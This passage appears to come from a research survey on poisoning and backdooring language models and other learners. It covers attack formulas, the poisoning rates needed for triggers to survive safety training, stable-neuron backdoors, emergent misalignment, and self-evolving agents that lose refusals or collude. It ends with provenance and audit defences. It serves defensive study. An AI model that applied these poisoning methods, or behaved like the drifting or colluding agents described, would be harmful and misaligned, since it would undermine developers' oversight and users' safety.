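An attacker gains nothing by planning ahead against the centroid detector, because the largest shift they can cause now is also the best one for the long run. With more complicated models, a change that looks useful now may make later steps harder. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats the attack as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

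In their setting, items arrive one at a time from a fixed source. The attacker sees each item and the current model, and may change the item before the model trains on it. The attacker does not know what will arrive next or how the source generates it. The aim is to choose the altered items a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on to minimise:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( μ · g_nef(θₜ) + g_per(zₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The first term, g_nef, measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. The second, g_per, increases with how much the attacker changed the original item zₜ to produce aₜ. The attacker chooses μ to balance the two. The sum runs over all updates, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later updates less weight.

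The same formula covers several kinds of attack, depending on the choice of g_nef. The attacker can steer the model towards a chosen target model, push it away from a good version, or change its behaviour on special examples. Steering towards a target model is the closest to changing the model's objective, provided the attacker knows which weights would produce the desired objective.

Zhang and colleagues propose two practical methods. In the first, the attacker estimates the source from the items seen so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with the new information. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for choosing poisoned items, and needs no formula for how the victim learns. Both methods came close to the best possible attack in experiments on synthetic and real data.

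They also proved that the attacker pays a limited price for not knowing the source. If δ measures the error in the attacker's estimate of it, and C is the highest possible cost of a single step, the extra total cost is at most:

γCδ / (1 − γ)²

If the source draws from a finite set of items, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items the attacker has observed. This supports the claim that an adaptive attacker can learn during the attack, but the bound is weak for patient attackers. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900Cδ, while the total cost of any attack is at most 100C, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.01.

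The assumptions also favour the attacker, since they fit an insider or a data supplier better than an ordinary user.

### A gradual shift with a sudden result

Zhang and colleagues report that a greedy attacker, who optimises only the immediate step, does poorly compared with one who plans. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, in *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), find that a greedy attack can do nearly as well as one with full knowledge of future data. The results are compatible because the greedy attacker in the later paper first uses simulations based on past data to tune how heavily to weigh the model's next state. The later attack also changes labels, whereas the one Zhang and colleagues studied changes inputs.

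Margiotta and colleagues use a framework from statistical physics with a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher stands for the environment and supplies the correct label for every input. The student is the model that learns from these labels. The attacker intercepts each batch and replaces every label with a blend:

label = (1 − a) · correct label + a · attacker's label

The attacker wants the student to match the attacker's labels but also wants to keep a small, since larger changes cost more. C now stands for the price of altering labels. The solution is simple for a linear student that trains on very large batches. Over many updates the student learns whatever blend it receives, so it ends up a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. The attacker therefore chooses a to minimise (1 − a)² + Ca². Setting the slope to zero gives:

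a = 1 / (C + 1)

If the attacker weights altering labels three times as heavily as missing the target (C = 3), the student moves a quarter of the way to the target. With equal weights (C = 1), it moves halfway.

The halfway point matters when the model sorts items into two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed. Before the student reaches halfway, each of its scores is closer to zero than it should be but still has the correct sign. Just past halfway, every score changes sign. In this idealised case, accuracy drops from 100% to zero as C falls below 1, although the weights change only gradually. Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and the same general features with larger image networks.

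A test that counts only right and wrong answers could therefore miss most of the drift. Measuring the model's confidence in its answers would reveal the drift earlier.

Batch size affects the outcome as well. If the attacker applies the same a to a whole batch of P items, the average student under a greedy attack ends up this far towards the target:

d = 1 / [ C · P/(P + 2) + 1 ]

At C = 1, the student moves 75% of the way with batches of one item, 55% with batches of ten and 50% with very large ones. The attacker can tailor the change to a single item, but in a large batch the changes must work on average across the items. Large batches don't limit the attacker in this way if the attacker can choose a different a for every item.

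Most of these results assume that the attacker can alter every label in the stream, so they fit a compromised label supplier better than a few dishonest users among many honest ones.

The sudden collapse in this model is a side effect of steady pressure. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, showed that an attacker can also cause one deliberately. The attacker first makes a series of changes that keep accuracy within its normal range but leave the model unusually sensitive to a later batch. A single update on that batch then sharply lowers accuracy before anyone monitoring it can react. In the most striking simulation, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 28% in one step.

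Pang and colleagues report that figure from experiments on federated learning, in which participants train on their own devices and send in changes to the model instead of data. An attacker in this setting has more direct control than someone who can only supply training items. In the simulations where the attacker altered images, the largest one-step drops were about 12 percentage points. The attacker also knew the state of the model throughout. The attack was designed to break the model, so it provides little evidence about steering one towards a new objective. But it shows that a long run of normal test scores cannot guarantee that the next update is safe.

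### Drift without an attacker

Models can also drift when nobody is attacking them. Recent studies have examined "self-evolving" agents, which use their own experience to improve themselves. Some of these agents retrain their weights, while others leave the weights unchanged and save notes, rules or tools for later use.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both kinds. For retraining, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. They applied it to two open models with 7 billion parameters for 200 steps and measured every ten steps how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The rate declined gradually in both, although the models had generated the training data themselves. A computer-use agent that trained itself on tasks related to its recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions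 and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The largest fall in refusal rate came from an agent whose weights did not change. The agent, which ran on the 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, worked through three rounds of programming tasks and wrote down strategies it found useful. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. This comparison does not show whether the content of the strategies caused the change or whether any long text about solving coding problems would also have reduced refusals.

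Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, also studied drift through text. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model mathematics problems, deducting 0.2 points when it used reasoning alone and 0.7 when it used a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. In each round, the model worked through easy problems, where using the tool was seldom worth the larger deduction, and the researchers added the record of its choices and rewards to its next prompt. They then tested it on hard problems.

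One version had received extra reinforcement learning to encourage it to use the tool. Over five rounds, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. In the version without this extra training, tool use fell from 45.2% to 24.8%, but accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. The extra training raised the model's initial tool use but did not prevent the later decline.

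These numbers look more like a gradual approach to a limit than the tipping point Han and colleagues describe. The trained model's tool use fell by 15.9 points in the first round, 8.9 in the second and about 5 in each of the last two, which resembles the curve in the one-number illustration.

Their second experiment better supports the idea of tipping. Eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and each could see what the others had done. Colluders gained 20% if enough of them joined in and lost 20% otherwise, while the rest kept what they had. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged others and collusion spread, even among agents that had been trained against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. Each agent's behaviour changed what the others learned from, as happens when clean data shift in response to a model.

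The most careful comparison is in *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In the first half of each sequence, the agent could rewrite its rules, memory handling or tools in response to feedback. They then switched off further changes and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. A matching agent that had never been able to change itself attempted the same tasks. They tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

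The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. This difference greatly exaggerates the harm, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find tests that the self-modifying agent failed and its unchanged partner passed. Self-modification still increased failures across all 3,435 candidate tests from the search, where the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24%). Only the self-modifying agent failed in 514 of these tests, and only the unchanged agent failed in 242.

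Many failures began with a sensible change that the agent later applied too widely. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request instead of by default. Changes to tools caused failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changes to rules and 37% for changes to memory.

Only the retraining experiments by Shao and colleagues involve drift caused by updates to the model's weights. In the other cases, the drift comes from accumulated text, so the developer could undo it by deleting that text, unless a later model had trained on logs of the agent's work.

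### The gap in the evidence

None of these studies shows an attacker slowly shifting a large language model over many real updates. The attacks on network monitors and image classifiers involved repeated updates, but the models were much simpler. The studies of self-evolving agents used large language models without anyone trying to corrupt them. Among the studies of user feedback, Williams and colleagues came closest, since they retrained repeatedly, though with no deliberate attacker.

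A convincing test would put two copies of a language model through the same long series of updates and add a small, constant share of poison to the data for one of them. The unpoisoned copy is essential because models drift even without poison. Real or simulated users would also have to react to each new version, since using a fixed set of clean data would amount to assuming that f is zero. To detect a changed objective, the researchers would need to test both copies in situations unlike any of the poisoned examples.

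## How far a poisoned change spreads and how long it lasts

Training a model on narrow examples can change how it behaves on subjects the examples never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked the model a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

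Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant slipped them in unasked. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

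### Replications, and the part played by forgetting

The effect extends beyond code and OpenAI's models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and used Microsoft's Phi-4 in some tests. Their training sets included insecure code, risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. They tested the models on 24 questions from the original research, 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 ordinary chatbot questions. Other language models scored the answers.

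In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became in other areas. The researchers tried several learning-rate schedules to teach a model the risky financial advice without making it misaligned in other areas, but none made a meaningful difference. They cite earlier work which found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrowly misaligned one. If so, an attacker may cause a broad change without intending to.

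The models' internal activity suggests how the change spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared activations, the values a model computes as it reads a prompt, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for unrelated test prompts in directions similar to those for the training prompts. The shifts tended to be more similar when the two kinds of prompt had produced overlapping activations before fine-tuning. A similar condition applied to user ratings, which could affect the model's answer to another user's question only if the two prompts called for partly the same change in the weights.

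However, some of the broad misbehaviour may come from forgetting, because developers teach a model to be safe late in its training and later fine-tuning can overwrite this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues built two datasets from real answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset produced some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to be malicious, so the result fits a model partly losing its safety training better than one learning a bad character.

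The narrow data must have contributed something beyond forgetting. Forgetting alone would leave a fine-tuned model behaving much like the same model before its safety training, and the evidence for that resemblance is mixed. On the two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned and pretrained models had an average correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Their typical scores also usually differed.

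These experiments apply less well to an attacker who controls a small feed, because the whole fine-tuning set came from one narrow source, and a web publisher or a few dishonest users would supply only a small part of a developer's data. A company that sells a specialised dataset is better placed, especially if the developer trains a separate update on it, and could cause wide damage with examples about a single subject. But the misbehaviour in these studies was general, so a developer is likely to notice it, and the attacker would have little control over its direction.

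### A preference passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, describes a preference passing from one model to another through lists of numbers. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. In one test, where the animal was the owl, GPT-4.1 nano named it as its favourite about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards.

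Numbers from a teacher without the preference did not have this effect, so training on number lists alone did not cause it. The preference also generally did not pass between a teacher and a student built on different base models. This suggests that the signal depends on how a particular model's weights link unrelated outputs, rather than on a hidden meaning in the numbers that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its student, also trained only on filtered numbers, gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions.

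A later study found the effect to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3-4B, two openly released models. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the table of the model's original weights, and W is the table it uses after training. Training changes only B and A, two much smaller tables. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complicated the change to the weights can be. The number α controls the size of that change.

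Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and varied the rank of the LoRA addition. Preferences generally passed on weakly at very low ranks, more strongly at middle ranks and weakly again at high ones. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on at all. When they trained all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA addition, the effect disappeared.

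The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. In one test, student models were trained from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

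The researchers traced much of this to the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt. Most of the effect vanished when they switched off the LoRA addition only at that word, and most of it returned when they switched the addition on only there. The system prompt was acting much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one.

The phenomenon may not be wholly an artefact of LoRA, despite the paper's title. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which adjusts the weights by a method OpenAI does not disclose. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both began with the same weights. The proof does not require LoRA, but it does not establish how large the effect will be after ordinary training, and Nief and colleagues' results show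 that it can be negligible.

Most outsiders could make little use of this channel. An attacker would need a teacher closely related to the target model, and the student in these experiments trained only on the teacher's output. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, since the two may share starting weights. A corrupted version might pass on a trait through data that look harmless to a person. Current evidence suggests that much of the trait would be lost with full fine-tuning or a different system prompt.

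### Why broad misbehaviour does not establish a new objective

To claim that a model's learned objective has changed, a researcher would need to show that its bad answers serve a common goal, and that the model keeps pursuing that goal when the wording, the task or the easiest method changes.

The studies of emergent misalignment do not show that the model adopted a new objective. In the original experiment, the model still answered most of the selected questions acceptably. In the later one, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 across questions, with higher scores meaning safer answers. This uneven behaviour does not rule out a new objective, because a model with a harmful goal might behave well much of the time to hide it. But partial forgetting, or a habit of imitating an unpleasant character, would also explain the scores.

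The case for a changed objective is weaker still for subliminal learning. A preference for wolves that disappears when the system prompt is removed is hardly something the model tends to bring about across situations. A more useful experiment would plant a specific aim, such as favouring one supplier, and test the model on unfamiliar tasks. A generally misaligned model would behave badly in many ways, whereas a model that had learned to favour the supplier would consistently make choices that helped that supplier, including some that were otherwise harmless.

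### Poison at two stages of training

In continual learning, a poisoned change must also last through later updates. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot provides a shorter test of this, since that training also happens in stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* examined poisoning at two of those stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and the preference training that follows.

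The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers and added a trigger to the requests. When 2% of the refusals (90 examples) were poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the trigger, and the model still refused without it. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the success rate to almost zero in every model.

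The attack was more effective when the attacker also poisoned the preference data by reversing the raters' choices on prompts containing the same trigger. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen3 model trained with DPO.

| Share of refusal examples poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
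| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion", because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. With DPO, however, only the poison in the fine-tuning data was harmless alone. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data was enough for a highly successful attack, and poisoning the fine-tuning data as well mainly reduced how much preference data the attacker needed to poison.

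That saving is larger than the percentages suggest, because they refer to datasets of different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 examples. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments with the same kind of harmlessness data, half a percent was 212 comparisons. If the dataset here was about as large, the attacker used about 23 poisoned answers instead of some 200 poisoned comparisons and achieved a slightly higher success rate.

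The description fits PPO better. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons used for the reward model and PPO had almost no effect on its own. When the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals earlier in training, the attack was strong on the larger models, but the smallest Qwen3 model resisted it even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the comparisons. The combination probably worked because the earlier poison taught the policy to write harmful answers after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model could then reinforce.

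In further tests, the poisons did not strengthen each other when the two stages used different triggers, as they might if two people attacked independently. When the prompt contained both triggers, the later poison largely determined the result. "Collaboration" therefore requires one attacker with access to both stages, or two who agree on a trigger.

In the other test, which had three stages, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. This was the direct test of whether later poison can revive a backdoor, so it bears on their claim that clean preference training merely deactivates a backdoor and leaves it in the weights. In the successful two-stage attacks, the second stage was always poisoned and may have preserved the backdoor rather than revived it. The result suggests that, in a model that keeps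 learning, a clean update between two poisoned ones could weaken the attack considerably, at least when the clean data concern the same behaviour.

### Why some pretraining poison survives

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned models during pretraining and found that most of their attacks survived all the later training stages, which seems at first to contradict the results above. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then trained the models on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO to make them helpful and safe.

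Three of the attacks were backdoors. One made a model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which may contain private information, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack used no trigger and taught the model to favour one side in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones.

The gibberish attack was the most durable. After the clean training, some poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and the attack still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The attack on private prompts also lasted, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it extracted more text than a well-known method that works without poisoning. Poisoned models also still made the biased comparisons when the same questions were reworded. Only the backdoor for harmful requests failed to last, since the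 poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure.

That failure largely removes the contradiction, because the sequential experiments also planted a backdoor for harmful requests. In both studies, the later training included many harmful requests with safe answers. These requests differed from the attacker's mainly in lacking the trigger, so learning to refuse them would also tend to weaken the backdoor. The model could learn little from the same clean data about random text after a trigger, or about which of two printers is better.

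A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let s₀ be the strength of a planted behaviour before any clean updates, and suppose that each update removes a fraction k of what remains. After t updates, the strength is:

sₜ = s₀ · (1 − k)ᵗ

If the clean data are directly relevant to the poisoned behaviour and k is 0.1, 12% of the effect remains after 20 updates. If they are barely relevant and k is 0.001, 98% remains. Because k depends on how the later data relate to the poison, the same clean training can remove one backdoor and leave another almost intact. k is constant in the formula, but it can change from one update to the next.

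Other differences between the two studies may have contributed. An attacker who poisons 0.1% of 100 billion tokens supplies 100 million tokens, far more than the few dozen answers in the sequential attack. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect, a lower standard than a high success rate. Their backdoor for harmful requests did have an effect, as the trigger often made the models' answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models, which were trained for only about 5% of a full pretraining run, were too weak to learn the intended behaviour properly.

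In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors of this general kind by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data, and later safety training did not reliably remove them. They had much more control over training than an attacker who can only publish web pages. But even if training on similar prompts has removed one backdoor, a developer cannot assume that such training has removed another.

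### Backdoors that survive later tasks

Research on continual learning usually tests a model on a sequence of separate tasks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) found that ordinary backdoors tend to fade in this setting. They planted three known kinds of backdoor in an image classifier during the first of five tasks, then trained it on clean data for the others. Depending on the kind of backdoor, the classifier stopped responding to the trigger during the second, third or fourth task. Attention maps showed that the classifier's attention moved from the trigger back to the object in the picture.

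The researchers then looked for a part of the network where a backdoor would last longer. Some neurons, the small computing units in a network, mattered a great deal to the first task and changed little while the model learned later ones. In one test, their weights changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Different tasks relied on mostly different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks, so later training often left the neurons important to an earlier task largely unchanged.

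In the attack they call a latent task backdoor, the attacker places the backdoor in these stable neurons by changing the loss for a single task to:

L_latent = L_trigger + max(0, L_clean − e)

L_trigger is low when the model gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger, and L_clean is low when it answers ordinary inputs correctly. Once L_clean drops below the tolerance e, the second term is zero, and training concentrates on the backdoor as long as the model remains accurate enough to avoid suspicion. The attacker chooses a place in the network where k in the decay formula is small.

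Across six continual-learning methods, three image datasets and two types of network, the backdoor's success rate was usually around 90% and never below 82%. When the researchers put the backdoor in randomly chosen neurons instead, it began to fail at the second task, which supports their explanation. They also ran one test on text, training BERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts in ten successive tasks. The backdoor worked 93.4% of the time on average and 85% after the last task.

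This attacker needs much more than access to a training feed. The latent attack requires control of the training process for one task, which an insider or the publisher of a pretrained model might have. A second version alters the code that computes the loss, for example in a shared software library, and affects every task. An attacker who can only supply data would have to rely on something like the ordinary backdoors, which faded within a few tasks. The experiments therefore show that a backdoor can last through later updates, but not that poisoned data alone could make one last that long.

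Several continual-learning methods protect old knowledge by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, much as λ does in the update rule. Such a penalty slows new poison, but it can also preserve poison that is already there. In these tests, the latent attack succeeded about equally often against methods with a penalty and methods that replay old examples, although the attacker had to use more neurons against replay because replay let the weights move further.

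### Poison that makes a model forget

An attacker can also exploit a model's tendency to forget. When a neural network learns a new task, it may lose its ability on older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several attacks are designed to worsen this forgetting, which continual-learning methods are meant to limit.

Li and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, began with an attack that would be easy to detect. If the training data included examples from an old task with the wrong labels, the model would soon unlearn that task. PACOL makes small changes to other training examples until they push the weights in nearly the same direction:

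∇L(altered examples) ≈ ∇L(old examples with wrong labels)

If these two slopes of the loss match, a training step on the altered examples does the same damage, even though none of them has an obviously wrong label. The derivation covers a single step with no protection against forgetting, so the attacker repeats the matching at different points in training to make success more likely. The attacker needs data from more than one task and access to the model.

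*BrainWash* (2024), by Abbasi and colleagues, requires less data. The attacker has only the current task's data, but can inspect the model and use it to recover information about earlier tasks. Both attacks are more realistic for an insider, or for someone attacking a model with public weights, than for an ordinary contributor.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested an attacker with neither advantage, who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions such as blurring and leaves the labels correct. On a simple dataset, the most damaging version of the attack blurs the images in half of the task's classes. The classifier can then tell the classes apart by the blur without learning what the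 objects look like.

The researchers trained a classifier on five tasks, each with two classes of object, using a method called Learning without Forgetting. Blurring the images of one class in the third task reduced final accuracy across all ten classes from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points on the two earlier tasks and by 13.7 on the two later ones, although the attacker had not changed the data for those tasks. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the same attack reduced overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9%.

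The harm to other tasks depended on training the classifier on one task after another. When the researchers trained a classifier on all the tasks together with the same blurred images, accuracy on the other tasks did not fall. Storing 2,000 clean examples from earlier tasks and mixing them into later training gave similar protection. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection depends on the stored examples being clean, which a developer could not take for granted if an attacker had also poisoned earlier tasks.

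The attacker needs almost complete control of the task. Blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes worked much less well than blurring all of them. The poisoned images made up only 5% of the entire dataset in the 100-class test, but they had to arrive together. A company that supplies all the data for one small update could realistically have this control, but a few accounts whose ratings mix with everyone else's are unlikely to.

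When Pawlak and colleagues increased the weight of the protection against forgetting from 1 to 10, the relative loss of accuracy on later tasks fell from 12.6% to 7.4%, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1% to 7.1%. The rise may be partly because a model with stronger protection retains more of its earlier ability, and so has more to lose.

For deployed chatbots, the most worrying target would be safety training. The three forgetting attacks were tested on image classifiers, where forgetting meant mislabelling pictures, so it is an inference that such poison could make a language model forget its safety training. More direct evidence shows that safety training can weaken without a specially designed attack. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which even fine-tuning on benign answers somewhat weakened a model's safety, and their own test with highly rated chemistry answers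 suggests the same.

Replaying old pictures, the remedy that worked for images, may not carry over either. The closest equivalent is to mix safety examples into every update, which might stop a model from forgetting how to refuse. But safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Forgetting was not the only problem there, because the rest of the data rewarded the harmful behaviour.

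## Checking where training data came from

Provenance records let a developer check where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. They come from a series of checks, each covering a different point on the data's way into the model. The examples here are an article about a drug's doses, which a developer's crawler collects from a hospital's website, and a thumbs-up that a user gives to a chatbot's answer about the same drug.

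### From the source to the model version

The developer first identifies the source by recording the article's web address, the time of the crawl and, ideally, who controls the domain. For the rating, the developer records the account, the prompt, the answer and the version of the model that wrote it. These details stop a stranger from submitting ratings in another user's name and let the developer refuse unknown sources, but they don't stop the hospital or the account's real owner from supplying bad data. A web address is also weak proof of identity, because anyone who buys the hospital's domain after it expires takes over the address too.

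A cryptographic hash lets a developer check that a file hasn't changed since a dataset's maintainer recorded it. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the maintainer publishes the hash of a hospital's article along with its address, a developer who downloads the page a year later can hash it again and discard it if the hashes differ. This protects against someone who bought the domain in the meantime and altered the article. It doesn't help if the article already gave a false dose when the maintainer hashed it, and the developer would also discard the page if the hospital had since corrected a mistake.

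A thumbs-up means nothing without the answer it refers to, so its hash must cover both. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows how to do this for labelled sound recordings. Each recording gets a hash of this form:

ℓᵢ = SHA-256( idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ )

For each recording, a program joins the identifier, the label and the hashes of the recording's files end to end, then hashes the result. It combines these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. Reversing any label changes the root. Before loading any data, the training program compares the root with a signed copy and stops if they differ.

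A developer could store hashes of the ratings in a Merkle tree, and checking that one rating belongs to a set of a million would then take only about 20 hashes. The check would detect ratings that an intruder or employee reversed after the developer computed the tree's root hash, but not ratings that were dishonest when users submitted them.

A hash does not show who computed it, and someone who can replace a dataset on a server may be able to replace the published hash as well. A digital signature lets users detect this. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends signing original datasets, including the human feedback used in preference tuning. Anyone who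 later revises the data should sign the revision. Signatures protect against a compromised host or someone who intercepts a delivery, but not against a dishonest supplier who signs poisoned data.

Neither example item is likely to carry a signature from its creator. The hospital probably doesn't sign its web pages, so the first signature on the article is the crawler's, which shows only that the crawler received this text from this address. The chatbot company's server signs the rating, which shows that someone who was logged in to the account pressed the button.

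Content credentials are meant to start the record earlier, by attaching signed information about a file's origin and edits to the file itself. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. They suit photographs, video and audio better than ordinary web articles or thumbs-up ratings. A missing credential proves little, since much legitimate content has none and software can remove them. Even a valid credential does not by itself show whether the content is true, according to the NSA guidance.

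Before training, the developer's programs extract an article's text, remove duplicates and split the text into pieces, and the developer logs each step. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets that logs data files with their hashes, processing steps with their inputs and outputs, and the people or systems responsible. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes LIFEDATA, which records human judgements by storing successive versions of a dataset with its annotations and information about the annotators. The NSA recommends keeping such records in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

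With a complete log, an insider can't alter data between two steps without being detected, because the output of one step would no longer match the input of the next. But an insider with permission to write filters can poison the data through a step that the log records accurately. A log of Composer's early pipeline would have recorded the filter that dropped broken tool calls, but not that the filter encouraged the model to make more of them.

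Logs may also leave things out. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) points out that tools for building and testing software need complete lists of what each result depends on, and that these lists are often wrong. If a filter uses a list of blocked websites and the log omits that list, an attacker could change the training data by editing it.

Finally, the developer ties the log to a particular model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed statement that includes the hashes of the datasets, the code version, the training settings and the hash of the finished weights. Nobody can then swap in a different model file, or attach one model's records to another, without failing the check. In continual learning each version starts from the previous one, so its record should include the previous record:

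recordₜ = hash( recordₜ₋₁ ‖ dataₜ ‖ codeₜ ‖ weightsₜ )

If the developer later learns that the thumbs-up came from an attacker, the chain shows which update used it and which later versions descend from that update, but not how much the rating changed any of them.

### Proving what a model trained on

A dishonest developer could still sign a false statement. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways an outside auditor could test such statements. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor can then repeat the training between two saved copies and check whether the result is close to the second copy. An exact match is impossible because the hardware introduces small random differences.

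Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test. It relies on the fact that a model fits an item unusually well just after training on it:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

Here d is an item the developer claims to have used, W is a saved copy of the weights, and the held-out data played no part in training. If the claim is true, M should on average jump in the first copy saved after the model trained on d. The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The auditor can use the pattern to estimate an upper limit on the share of the listed data that the developer secretly skipped. The developer must also fix the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent another dataset that would lead to the same weights.

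These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But Choi and colleagues accept that any check using so little computation is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. A simple backdoor may need only 250 documents, so an insider who added that many to the data and left them off the list would probably escape notice. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would also pass the check, because the list would be accurate.

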